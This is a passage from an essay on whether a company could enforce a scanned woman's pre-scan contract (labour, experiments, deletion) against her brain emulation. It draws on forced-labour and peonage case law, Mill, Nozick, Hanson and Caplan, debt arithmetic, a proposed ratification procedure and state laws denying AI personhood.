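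The company would say that the emulation volunteered before the scan. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar argument in *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017). Forty-two Bangladeshi men had taken jobs picking strawberries after recruiters promised them €22 for a seven-hour day. They worked twelve-hour days under armed guards, and their employers kept delaying their pay. The men had no work permits and knew they would probably never get their wages if they left. When a large group of workers demanded their money in 2013, a guard fired on them and wounded about thirty.

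The men had agreed to the work at first. The court held that a worker's earlier consent is not enough to rule out forced labour. Workers are no longer offering their work voluntarily when an employer abuses its power or exploits their vulnerability.

Not every regretted contract is forced labour. The ruling would not help Ana's emulation if it could move to another employer and keep its earnings, but stayed for the good pay. But the company controls where the emulation lives, whether it runs and what happens to its wages, which is more power than the strawberry growers had. If the company uses that power to keep the emulation at work, Ana's signature would be a poor defence against a claim of forced labour.

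### Mill and Nozick on selling oneself

The law might be paternalistic. If people own their labour, perhaps they should be able to sell ten years of it irrevocably and get a better price.

John Stuart Mill generally opposed interfering with people's choices for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that we respect people's voluntary choices because we value their freedom, and that someone who sells themselves gives up all later freedom in a single act, which defeats the purpose of letting them choose.

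Ana's term is long but not permanent, so this argument applies to her only partly. An argument in Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) fits her case better. Mill says we can presume people are the best judges of their own interests only when they judge from experience, especially present experience. The presumption fails when someone makes a decision before experiencing a situation and cannot reverse it if experience shows it was a mistake. Mill was writing about long-term contracts in general, but his description covers someone who has never been an emulation and commits to working as one for ten years.

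Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that he believed a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. In his view, if your life is yours, you can give up your rights over it, and anyone who stops you is treating your life as partly theirs.

Nozick's view that people may sell themselves is the most useful one for the company. But he adds that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them, so if the emulation is a new person, his argument works against the company. Even if the emulation is Ana, she promised to work under an ordinary employment contract, which is not a sale of herself and did not give the company permission to force her to work.

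The company could fix the second problem by asking later customers for explicit permission to use force. The best reply to that version is Jackson's point that a volunteer who gives up the right to leave also makes things worse for competing workers who keep it. Copying would greatly magnify this effect. Robin Hanson notes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery and even one productive emulation became a slave, copies of it could fill a whole sector of the economy. One person's choice would then determine the working terms for everyone in that trade.

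### Copies that start life in debt

Hanson's 1994 article on uploads shows how agreements like Ana's could become common without anyone using force. He imagines an upload, a contract lawyer, deciding whether to copy herself. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, so the copy would have to start without them. Assuming she doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around, Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy's life to be worth living.

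The copy can start with no money. If it can earn more than the minimum it needs for a decent life, a lender can advance the price of its brain and body, and it can repay the loan from its wages. Uploads who accept this reasoning would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level any of them would accept.

Lenders would mainly worry about default. Hanson suggests that they could refuse to deal with any upload if one of its copies had deliberately failed to repay, or could lend to a whole family of copies together. Either arrangement would probably improve repayment, but an emulation that refused to repay would then harm copies that had not refused, giving them a strong reason to put pressure on it. Human families sometimes face such pressure from moneylenders, and few people approve of it.

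Hanson's argument reasonably explains why an upload might make an indebted copy, and it gives the upload a reason to think she has not harmed the copy. But if the copy is a new person, it does not owe anyone the cost of creating it, just as a child does not owe the cost of being born.

In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicts that wages would fall quickly. Once about a thousand scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. Ana's successors would then have very little left to repay anyone.

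### Hanson and Caplan on whether emulations would be slaves

The economist Bryan Caplan expects something much worse than debt. In an exchange with Hanson in 2016, he predicted that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves with little human personality. His argument runs as follows:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either.
2. People would at first control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests.
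3. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners do not know what the workers can do, especially if owners can choose docile people to copy.
4. Copying removes this ignorance. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and then threaten all the others with pain if they did worse.
5. As the number of emulations grew, treating them well would cost more, and because owners had selected them for docility, they would be unlikely to rebel.

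This prediction does not upset Caplan, because he thinks emulations would not be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. Anyone who thinks emulations would be conscious has to take the prediction as a warning.

Caplan set out these steps in answer to *The Future of Slavery*, where Hanson treats slavery as a bundle of different kinds of control. An owner may threaten pain to force particular actions, as on a galley, or let the worker manage the details and keep some of the income. A creditor may let the worker choose a job and a home as long as the worker repays a loan. Workers and their friends may also buy back all these rights. The most profitable arrangement depends on the job. Full control suited mines and plantations but works badly in complex jobs that need judgement and goodwill, where an unhappy worker can easily do damage. Hanson expects most emulations to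 have complex jobs, so he thinks "debt should be good enough" for their creditors.

He adds in *The Age of Em* that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. If a worker produces only slightly more than it costs to run, an owner gains little by taking the difference, and guards or monitors could cost more than the owner gains.

Caplan's fourth step is probably his weakest. Testing copies works well for a short, standard task, but it is a poor way to measure what someone could achieve in a job that changes over several years. Peter McCluskey, a reader of his post, pointed out that fast emulations would be hard to supervise. If a human owner checked on them once a day, they might live for three or four years between checks. Owners could use other emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

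Caplan's first step is more convincing, and Hanson's argument about efficiency does little to weaken it. Even if slavery would usually be inefficient, an inefficient practice can last a long time when the law permits it. Hanson also accepts that slavery would probably be more efficient in some jobs.

Replacing ownership with debt would also not be very comforting. Hanson says that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave with some control over the details of the work. He also notes that most slavery today is debt bondage. The Supreme Court said essentially the same about peonage. A debt is compatible with freedom only if the debtor can stop working for the creditor, so Hanson's more hopeful forecast depends on whether emulations could leave.

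### How long Ana's debt would last

Suppose Ana's emulation changes its mind, accepts the labour clause and earns $150,000 per subjective year. Running it while it works, with office software and technical support, costs $100,000 of that, double the cost assumed earlier for just keeping it running. That leaves $50,000 per subjective year for the debt, if it spends nothing on itself and pays no tax.

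At $50,000 a year, the emulation would need forty years to repay $2 million without interest, so $1.5 million would still be unpaid when the ten-year term ended. If the company charges 3% a year, the first year's interest is $60,000. The debt then grows by $10,000 despite the payment, and at that rate the emulation can never repay the loan.

| Annual interest | First year's interest | Debt after ten years | Time to repay |
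|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1.5 million | 40 years |
| 1% | $20,000 | $1.69 million | About 51 years |
| 2% | $40,000 | $1.89 million | About 81 years |
| 3% | $60,000 | $2.11 million | Never |

The table assumes that the emulation runs at human speed. Hanson observed in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to fast uploads, because they do more work before each payment falls due. At ten times human speed, the emulation would have $500,000 left over per calendar year, far more than the $60,000 of interest. It would clear the debt in a little over four calendar years, but would still experience about 43 years of work.

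Whoever sets the emulation's speed therefore decides whether it can ever repay its debt. The company could slow the machine for maintenance while interest kept accruing, or write the contract to charge 3% interest per subjective year at any speed. Ana could easily miss the importance of such a clause. A fair agreement would at least suspend interest whenever the company paused or slowed the emulation.

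Cheaper computers might not help the emulation repay its debt faster. If running costs fall to $10,000 a year and competition pushes the emulation's wage down to four times that, the top of Hanson's range, it would have $30,000 a year for repayment instead of $50,000. The debt was set in dollars when wages were higher, so repaying it would take about 67 years even without interest.

If the contract requires the emulation to work until it has repaid everything, the ten-year term has no effect, and at 3% the service never ends. Alabama once had a similar system, in which an employer could pay a convict's fine and take repayment in farm work. A convict who stopped working committed a new offence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was peonage, because the threat of repeated prosecutions could keep someone at work.

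In the United States, human debtors who cannot pay can usually cancel most ordinary debts through bankruptcy, without the lender's agreement. The company's contract does not mention this option. Lenders know debtors have it and are more careful about whom they lend to. If emulations had the same right, a company would have little reason to lend $2 million to someone who could spare only $50,000 a year. Fewer people could then afford a scan, which is a real drawback, but nobody should offer a loan that makes sense only if the borrower can never escape it.

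### When quitting stops the hardware

American law would let the emulation quit and owe money instead. A human worker who does this can look for another job and perhaps dispute the debt, but an emulation whose wages pay for its computer would stop running when the money ran out. If it must either work for the company or be switched off, the right to quit would give it almost no protection.

The company could reply that most people have to work to eat. An employer who stops paying someone who has resigned isn't guilty of forced labour, even if that person may go hungry, and the company could say that it is only declining to give away electricity.

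This would be a good reply if the emulation could leave on its own, but it can move only if the company sends its data to another operator, and it can look for a job only if the company lets it contact people outside. The Supreme Court described similar isolation in *Pollock*. Around 1907, recruiters told labourers that Maine's lumber camps were only a few miles from a town. Some then had to walk sixty or seventy miles into the forest, where they stayed all winter. State law made it a crime for labourers to leave with intent to defraud before they had worked off their advances, and local judges often convicted men without considering whether they had intended fraud.

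An employer who keeps someone seventy miles from the nearest road and then stops their food has done more than end their employment. Much the same is true of the company if it holds the emulation's only copy, blocks every way out, and then stops running it.

The right to quit would have no value unless the company let the emulation move to another operator, even while the emulation was in debt. The emulation would also need time to find one. Three months at full speed would cost about $25,000 at the working rate. Hanson estimates that running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so the same money would run the emulation for two and a half years at a tenth of the speed. It would still experience only three months, but more jobs might become available over the two and a half years. But a slow emulation would struggle in interviews, since a conversation it experienced as an hour would take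 the interviewer ten hours.

Some emulations would never find other work, particularly if copies of them had already filled the available jobs. Hanson thinks emulations could avoid slavery by running more slowly, and he expects slow retirement to be very cheap. Running Ana's emulation at a hundredth of human speed would cost about $1,000 a year. A $50,000 fund earning 2% a year after inflation would cover this indefinitely. That is only 2.5% of what the company spent on the scan, so the company could set the money aside before waking the emulation.

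This would be a poor life. The emulation would experience sixty years as about seven months, and everyone it had known would die before it had experienced a full year. Hanson also warns that slow retirees would depend on society remaining stable. But the emulation could refuse to work and still live, so the company would have to offer terms good enough to make it want to stay.

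## Letting the emulation accept or reject the agreements on waking

If the company has to offer terms that the emulation wants, it could ask the emulation. Under one possible rule, a pre-scan agreement would put no duties on an emulation until the emulation ratified it, meaning accepted it as its own after waking. Ana would then be signing something like a draft, which the emulation could accept, reject or try to renegotiate.

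The rule would need two limits. Ana's permission for the scan has to be valid when she gives it, because the emulation does not exist until afterwards. The company's promises to the emulation, such as a promise to keep it running for three months, should also bind from the start. Otherwise the company could wake the emulation and switch it off on the grounds that the emulation had not yet accepted them.

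### Minors' contracts and contracts for unformed companies

Existing law already gives people a choice like this in two situations.

The first is a contract signed by a minor. In most American states, the minor can cancel, or "disaffirm", the contract until they turn 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards. If they wait too long, or keep making payments as an adult, they have ratified it. The main exception is for necessaries, such as food, shelter and medical care. A minor who buys these owes their reasonable value, which may be less than the contract price.

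Courts disagree about what a minor has to give back when cancelling a purchase. In *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980), a Wisconsin teenager agreed to buy a used Oldsmobile for $1,250, and its engine failed within weeks. The state's highest court let him return the broken car and recover what he had paid. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), a 16-year-old bought a pickup for $4,900 and drove it until its engine failed. Tennessee's highest court said a seller who had dealt fairly could keep some of the price to cover the truck's use and lost value.

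In the second situation, someone makes a contract for a company that does not exist yet. In the English case *Kelner v. Baxter* (1866), the promoters of a hotel company ordered £900 of wine on its behalf before it legally existed. The company used the wine but failed before paying. The judges held that a company could not ratify a contract older than itself, so the promoters had to pay. Section 4.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) likewise allows a person to ratify an act only if they existed when it took place. American courts do let a new company adopt an earlier contract, expressly or by knowingly taking its benefits, but the promoter usually remains liable as well.

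### Which model fits the emulation

If the emulation is Ana, its position is closer to the minor's, because the person who signed is now better placed to judge. But unlike a minor, Ana was a competent adult when she signed. The law gives adults no general right to cancel a contract just because life under it turns out to be unfamiliar, so a legislature would have to create that right.

If the emulation is someone new, Ana resembles the hotel's promoters because she negotiated for a party that did not yet exist. Strictly speaking, that party can adopt her agreement but cannot ratify it.

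| | If the emulation is Ana | If the emulation is a new person |
|---|---|---|
| Closest model | A minor's contract | A contract for an unformed company |
| Before it answers | The agreement stands, but it can cancel | It owes nothing |
| If it accepts | Ana's original agreement binds it | A new agreement binds it from that day |
| If it rejects | It returns what it still has | The company turns to Ana or her estate |
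| If it says nothing | The agreement eventually binds it | It never owes anything |

Under both models, the emulation is bound if it clearly accepts the agreements and free if it clearly refuses, so a judge could enforce either answer without deciding whether the emulation is Ana. This is probably the best practical argument for ratification, since philosophers are unlikely to settle that question before the first case reaches court. But the models differ on the effect of silence and on what the emulation would owe after refusing, so a ratification procedure has to specify both.

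### A three-month procedure

On the first day, someone independent of the company would tell the emulation that none of Ana's clauses binds it. It would then have ninety subjective days to decide. It could reject a clause on any day, with immediate effect. It could accept a clause only from the thirtieth day, once it had some experience of its new life, and could withdraw an acceptance until the ninetieth.

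The emulation should run at human speed during this period, so that a day spent waiting for a lawyer is not much longer than a day for the emulation. The company could not experiment on it or require it to work. The emulation could try the job one paid day at a time without this counting as acceptance.

The company would have to disclose:

- the full agreement, with any recording Ana made of her reasons for signing
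- how long the debt would last at realistic wages and interest rates
- how many earlier emulations accepted or refused similar terms, and what happened to those that refused
- how often anyone has started this scan, whether other copies are running, and what technicians have changed in the model
- which other operators would take the emulation

The emulation would choose its own adviser from outside the company and talk to them over a channel the company could not monitor. The adviser's fee should be the same whatever the emulation decides.

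The emulation would also need guaranteed running time, or it might accept the agreements just to stay alive. The table uses the running costs assumed earlier and an invented fee for the adviser.

| What the company sets aside before waking the emulation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three months to decide, at $50,000 a year for basic running | $12,500 |
| An independent adviser | $10,000 |
| Three months to look for other work, at $100,000 a year with office software and support | $25,000 |
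| A fund for slow retirement at a hundredth of human speed | $50,000 |
| Total | $97,500 |

The total is a little under 5% of what the company spent on the scan.

Silence should count as rejection, because an emulation that says nothing may be frightened or confused, or the company may have cut off its messages. Treating silence as acceptance makes sense for a 25-year-old who has kept a car for seven years, because they have probably decided to keep it. Continuing to run should not count as acceptance either, because the emulation could decline the benefit of the scan only by dying, whereas the hotel company could have sent the wine back.

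### What the emulation owes after refusing

An emulation that rejects the agreements should return whatever it can, such as advance wages and confidential files, but it cannot return the scan. If Ana was dying, the company might argue that the scan was medical care and therefore a legal "necessary". A teenager may owe the reasonable value of an emergency operation, and the company could argue that someone whose life it saved owes the reasonable value of the scan.

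If the emulation is Ana, this argument is a serious one. But the reasonable value might be well below $2 million, and the company could collect it only as an ordinary debt, not in labour. If the emulation is a new person, the argument fails, because the scan did not rescue the emulation from anything.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the company claim against Ana's property, whoever ends up with it. Suppose again that she leaves a house and savings worth $700,000. If a court treats the emulation as Ana, the emulation keeps the property and pays the company out of it. If the property goes to her brother instead, her estate pays the company before he inherits. The company gets up to $700,000 in both cases and has no claim on the emulation's future wages, so neither side gains by changing its view of personal identity to suit the debt. If Ana survives the scan, she still owes whatever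 she personally agreed to pay.

The company could lose $1.3 million under this compromise. If the emulation is Ana, the compromise treats her more generously than the law normally treats a borrower who has just received what she paid for. Companies could insure against the loss, but the premiums would make scans more expensive.

### Ana's three clauses

The emulation should accept or reject each clause separately. If it rejects memory trials, the company may have good reason not to hire it for memory research, but the company should not be able to shorten the emulation's guaranteed running time because of any answer it gives.

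Ratification would matter most for the labour clause. The emulation might reject the ten-year term but offer to work for three, with no interest and a month's notice on either side. If it accepted the full ten years, it would become an ordinary employee with a debt and could still quit, because the limits on compelled labour apply even to workers who signed willingly.

If the emulation accepted the experiments clause, it would be giving fresh consent, which it could later withdraw. Researchers should ask again before every trial, because one trial could alter the emulation's mind and so affect its decision about the next. If they dulled its fear in March, its cheerful agreement to another trial in April might result from the first. The adviser should therefore record the emulation's original reasons and compare them with what it says later.

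Asking the emulation early on to accept the deletion clause would achieve very little, because even if it accepted in its third month, it could still refuse when the project ended. An early answer would mainly help the company plan. If the emulation expected to refuse, the company could start looking for another operator years in advance.

### Whether anyone would pay for the scan

Hanson expected uploads to appear in large numbers once investors saw that they could make money by funding them. If an emulation can reject the terms on waking, fewer investors will pay, and some people who would have kept their word may never get a scan, which is a serious loss, particularly for the dying.

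The cost depends on how many emulations refuse. On the earlier figures, a working emulation has $50,000 a year left after running costs, or $500,000 over ten years. Ignoring interest, the labour clause could therefore cover a scan costing at most $500,000, even if every emulation accepted and stayed. If half refused, the average per emulation would fall to $250,000. After setting aside $97,500 for each emulation, the company could spend $152,500 on each scan.

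A $2 million scan would therefore have to fall to about a thirteenth of its price before labour alone could pay for it, or to a quarter if every emulation accepted and stayed. If prices kept falling as steeply as Ana's example assumes, ratification would probably delay this kind of funding by a few years rather than prevent it. That delay could still be too long for someone who is dying, unless technicians could preserve their brain in the meantime.

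Investors face another problem. Once the company has paid for the scan, even a poor deal is better for it than none, so the emulation could reject fair terms just to get a discount. Economists call this hold-up, and investors who expected it would offer less at the start.

Investors could reduce the risk by changing how they get paid. Hanson suggests that funding for a copy might involve more risk-sharing than a simple loan and be "more like a joint investment". For example, an investor might offer the emulation a better wage in return for a capped share of its earnings. People could also pay for scans from savings, and governments or charities could pay for people without savings.

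Funders might also look for people who rarely say no, as Hanson expects lenders to do. Ratification would not remove this incentive and might strengthen it. High acceptance rates would therefore be weak evidence of good terms unless researchers knew how the funders had chosen the signers.

### Whether an identical mind would simply agree

An accurate emulation of Ana wakes with her values and remembers why she agreed. The same reasons should persuade the emulation, so asking it again may seem pointless.

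In the first minute this is probably right, and asking would take almost no effort. But Hanson points out that identical copies diverge as their experiences differ. By the ninetieth day the emulation knows what three months in the data centre are like, which Ana did not know. If it refuses, one likely explanation is that she misjudged the terms.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the terms are much worse than Ana thought. Suppose also that 70% of emulations would refuse such terms, while 5% would refuse terms as good as she expected. Out of 100 emulations, 14 would refuse bad terms and 4 would refuse acceptable ones. A refusal would therefore raise the probability that Ana had misjudged the terms from 20% to about 78%.

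The company would dispute the 5%, because the emulation already has the benefit of the scan and might refuse good terms to escape the debt. If 40% refused acceptable terms, there would be 32 such refusals, and the probability that Ana had misjudged the terms would rise only to about 30%. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of misjudgment when the emulation gains more by it. Refusing the labour clause could save it a lot of money, while refusing memory trials saves it nothing, so refusing the trials is better evidence that Ana underestimated how much she would mind.

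The emulation's right to refuse should not depend on this calculation, since people are free to turn down good offers. The calculation matters more for later customers. If most emulations reject a clause, the company should tell anyone thinking of signing it, and would be wise to rewrite it.

### Accepting terms from whoever controls the machine

*Sims and Vulnerability* uses a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish and can get it only from the other person, who is free to withhold it. Without safeguards, an emulation considering the company's offer would depend on the company for its computer in this way.

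In the article, a genie offers a man called Balthasar the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a hidden device that lets him change the child's mood or intelligence, or kill them, by remote control. The article uses the story to examine when it is permissible to create someone so vulnerable, but the story also casts doubt on contracts such a person signs. If the child grew up and signed a contract to work for Balthasar for ten years, few people would trust it, even if he had never used the device.

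Vrousalis's definition suggests guaranteeing running time, so that the company cannot withhold what the emulation needs, and offering a choice of operators, so that the emulation does not depend on one supplier. During the ninety days, an independent custodian should also control access to the model, so that the company cannot adjust the emulation's mood before asking for its answer. These measures would only reduce the pressure, but most people take jobs partly because they need money, and their contracts are still valid. The emulation's acceptance should count if it could have refused and gone on living tolerably.

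Somebody also has to check that the custodian does the job. *Sims and Vulnerability* doubts that regulators would be reliable, because they are no less self-interested than the people they regulate. It prefers competing protection agencies, which emulations would pay from their wages and could leave if the service was poor. However, an emulation that has just woken for the first time would not yet have any wages to pay an agency with.

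In a footnote, the article suggests that if uploading preserves identity, people could hire an agency before they are scanned. Ana could do this even if the emulation would be someone else, much as a grandparent can set up a trust for a grandchild not yet born. The emulation does not need to ratify this kind of pre-scan agreement, because it protects the emulation without placing any obligations on it.

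### Restarting the scan until one copy agrees

If one emulation refused, the company could start the same scan again. The second emulation might give the same answer in identical conditions, but the company could change the room, the adviser or the way it asked the question. If each emulation had an independent 10% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 65% after 10 starts, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

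The safeguards would make repeated starts expensive, because every emulation would need its own $97,500. Starting 22 would cost about $2.1 million, more than the original scan cost. But a company could break the rules by deleting the emulations that refuse and keeping the money, so the custodian should hold the scan and record every start.

The law should also stop the company from enforcing an acceptance it obtained by restarting a scan after a refusal. The willing copy has done nothing wrong and may want the job. It could work for as long as it liked, but the company could not sue it for leaving.

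Two copies might also be awake for legitimate reasons, and one might accept the agreements while the other rejects them. Each answer should bind only the copy that gives it. Nobody would then have to divide Ana's ten years between them, because a copy that accepts makes its own commitment, on terms it has seen. The company still could not collect the $2 million twice.

Hanson mentions the alternative of holding every copy responsible for what any one of them does, and letting copies share the risk through insurance. That could suit copies who chose to join, but it would be unfair to an emulation that woke to find its twin had already accepted for both of them. Staff should ask each copy privately and keep the answers confidential until both have decided, because a copy might find it hard to disagree with someone who thinks exactly as it does.

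### State laws that deny personhood to AI

An emulation that wants to cancel a contract in court needs standing, the right to bring a case. Liebman notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) that only legal persons have standing under current American rules. Several states are making it harder for anything that runs on a computer to qualify as a legal person. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood or related rights since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such bills.

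Under a 2022 Idaho law, artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The law is in the part of the state's code about who can be a party to a lawsuit, and it does not define artificial intelligence. An emulation could argue that it is Ana, who has been a person since birth, and so it is not asking to be granted personhood. This argument would be much weaker if a doctor had certified Ana's death.

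Utah's wording leaves less room, because Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) forbids courts and other public bodies to recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, as well as to grant it. It defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* but leaves artificial intelligence undefined. A lawyer could say that an emulation is not artificial intelligence. Hanson draws a similar distinction, comparing uploading to moving existing software onto a new machine, which engineers can do without knowing how to write it. But the law also covers inanimate objects, and a judge could easily decide that a program on a server is either an inanimate object or artificial intelligence. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals' legal rights, challenged the law in January 2025. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case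 that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide.

Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, is even harder to get around. According to the official summary on FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, it excludes AI, algorithms, software, computers and every other kind of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. An emulation is software running on a computer. The law firm Orrick says the act also excludes artificial intelligence from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". Because the act defines words in statutes, an emulation might still try to rely on contract rules that judges have developed.

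North Dakota may be more open than its place on the list suggests. Liebman explains that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest, but it had not become law by September 2026. The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computational methods. Researchers distinguish simulating a brain from emulating one, but a court would be unlikely to read that distinction into the bill, so Ana's emulation would very probably count as AI.

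The bill would declare the emulation nonsentient for all legal purposes and prevent it from owning anything. Whatever it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, most likely the company. But the bill would also void any attempt to hold an AI system liable, so the company could not sue the emulation for the $2 million or for refusing to work. The company could not enforce what Ana signed against the emulation, but it would not need to, because it would control the emulation as equipment.

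Supporters of these laws reasonably worry that companies might escape responsibility by blaming their software. An exception for emulations of identifiable people could leave the rules for ordinary AI products intact. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) says that none of the laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a process for scientific review. It suggests more general safeguards. The laws could lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or a major change in the science, as assessed by a body such as the National Academies, could trigger a review. Either would be an improvement, though an emulation that woke just after a renewal might have to wait years for the next one.

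Until the law changes, Ana could appoint a trustee before the scan and have the company promise the trustee that it will follow the procedure. A human trustee has standing in every state, so they could sue if the company ignored a refusal. *Sims and Vulnerability* suggests something similar for emulated animals, which cannot make contracts. Outsiders would sue on the animals' behalf and keep part of the damages, though the article notes that this would give them a financial interest in finding abuse. Paying them a fixed fee instead would avoid that problem.

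The trustee should have no power to accept terms for the emulation, since that would recreate the problem with Ana's signature. The agreement should also specify where the company may run the emulation. Otherwise, if the emulation refused in a state that recognised it as a person, the company could move it to Tennessee overnight.
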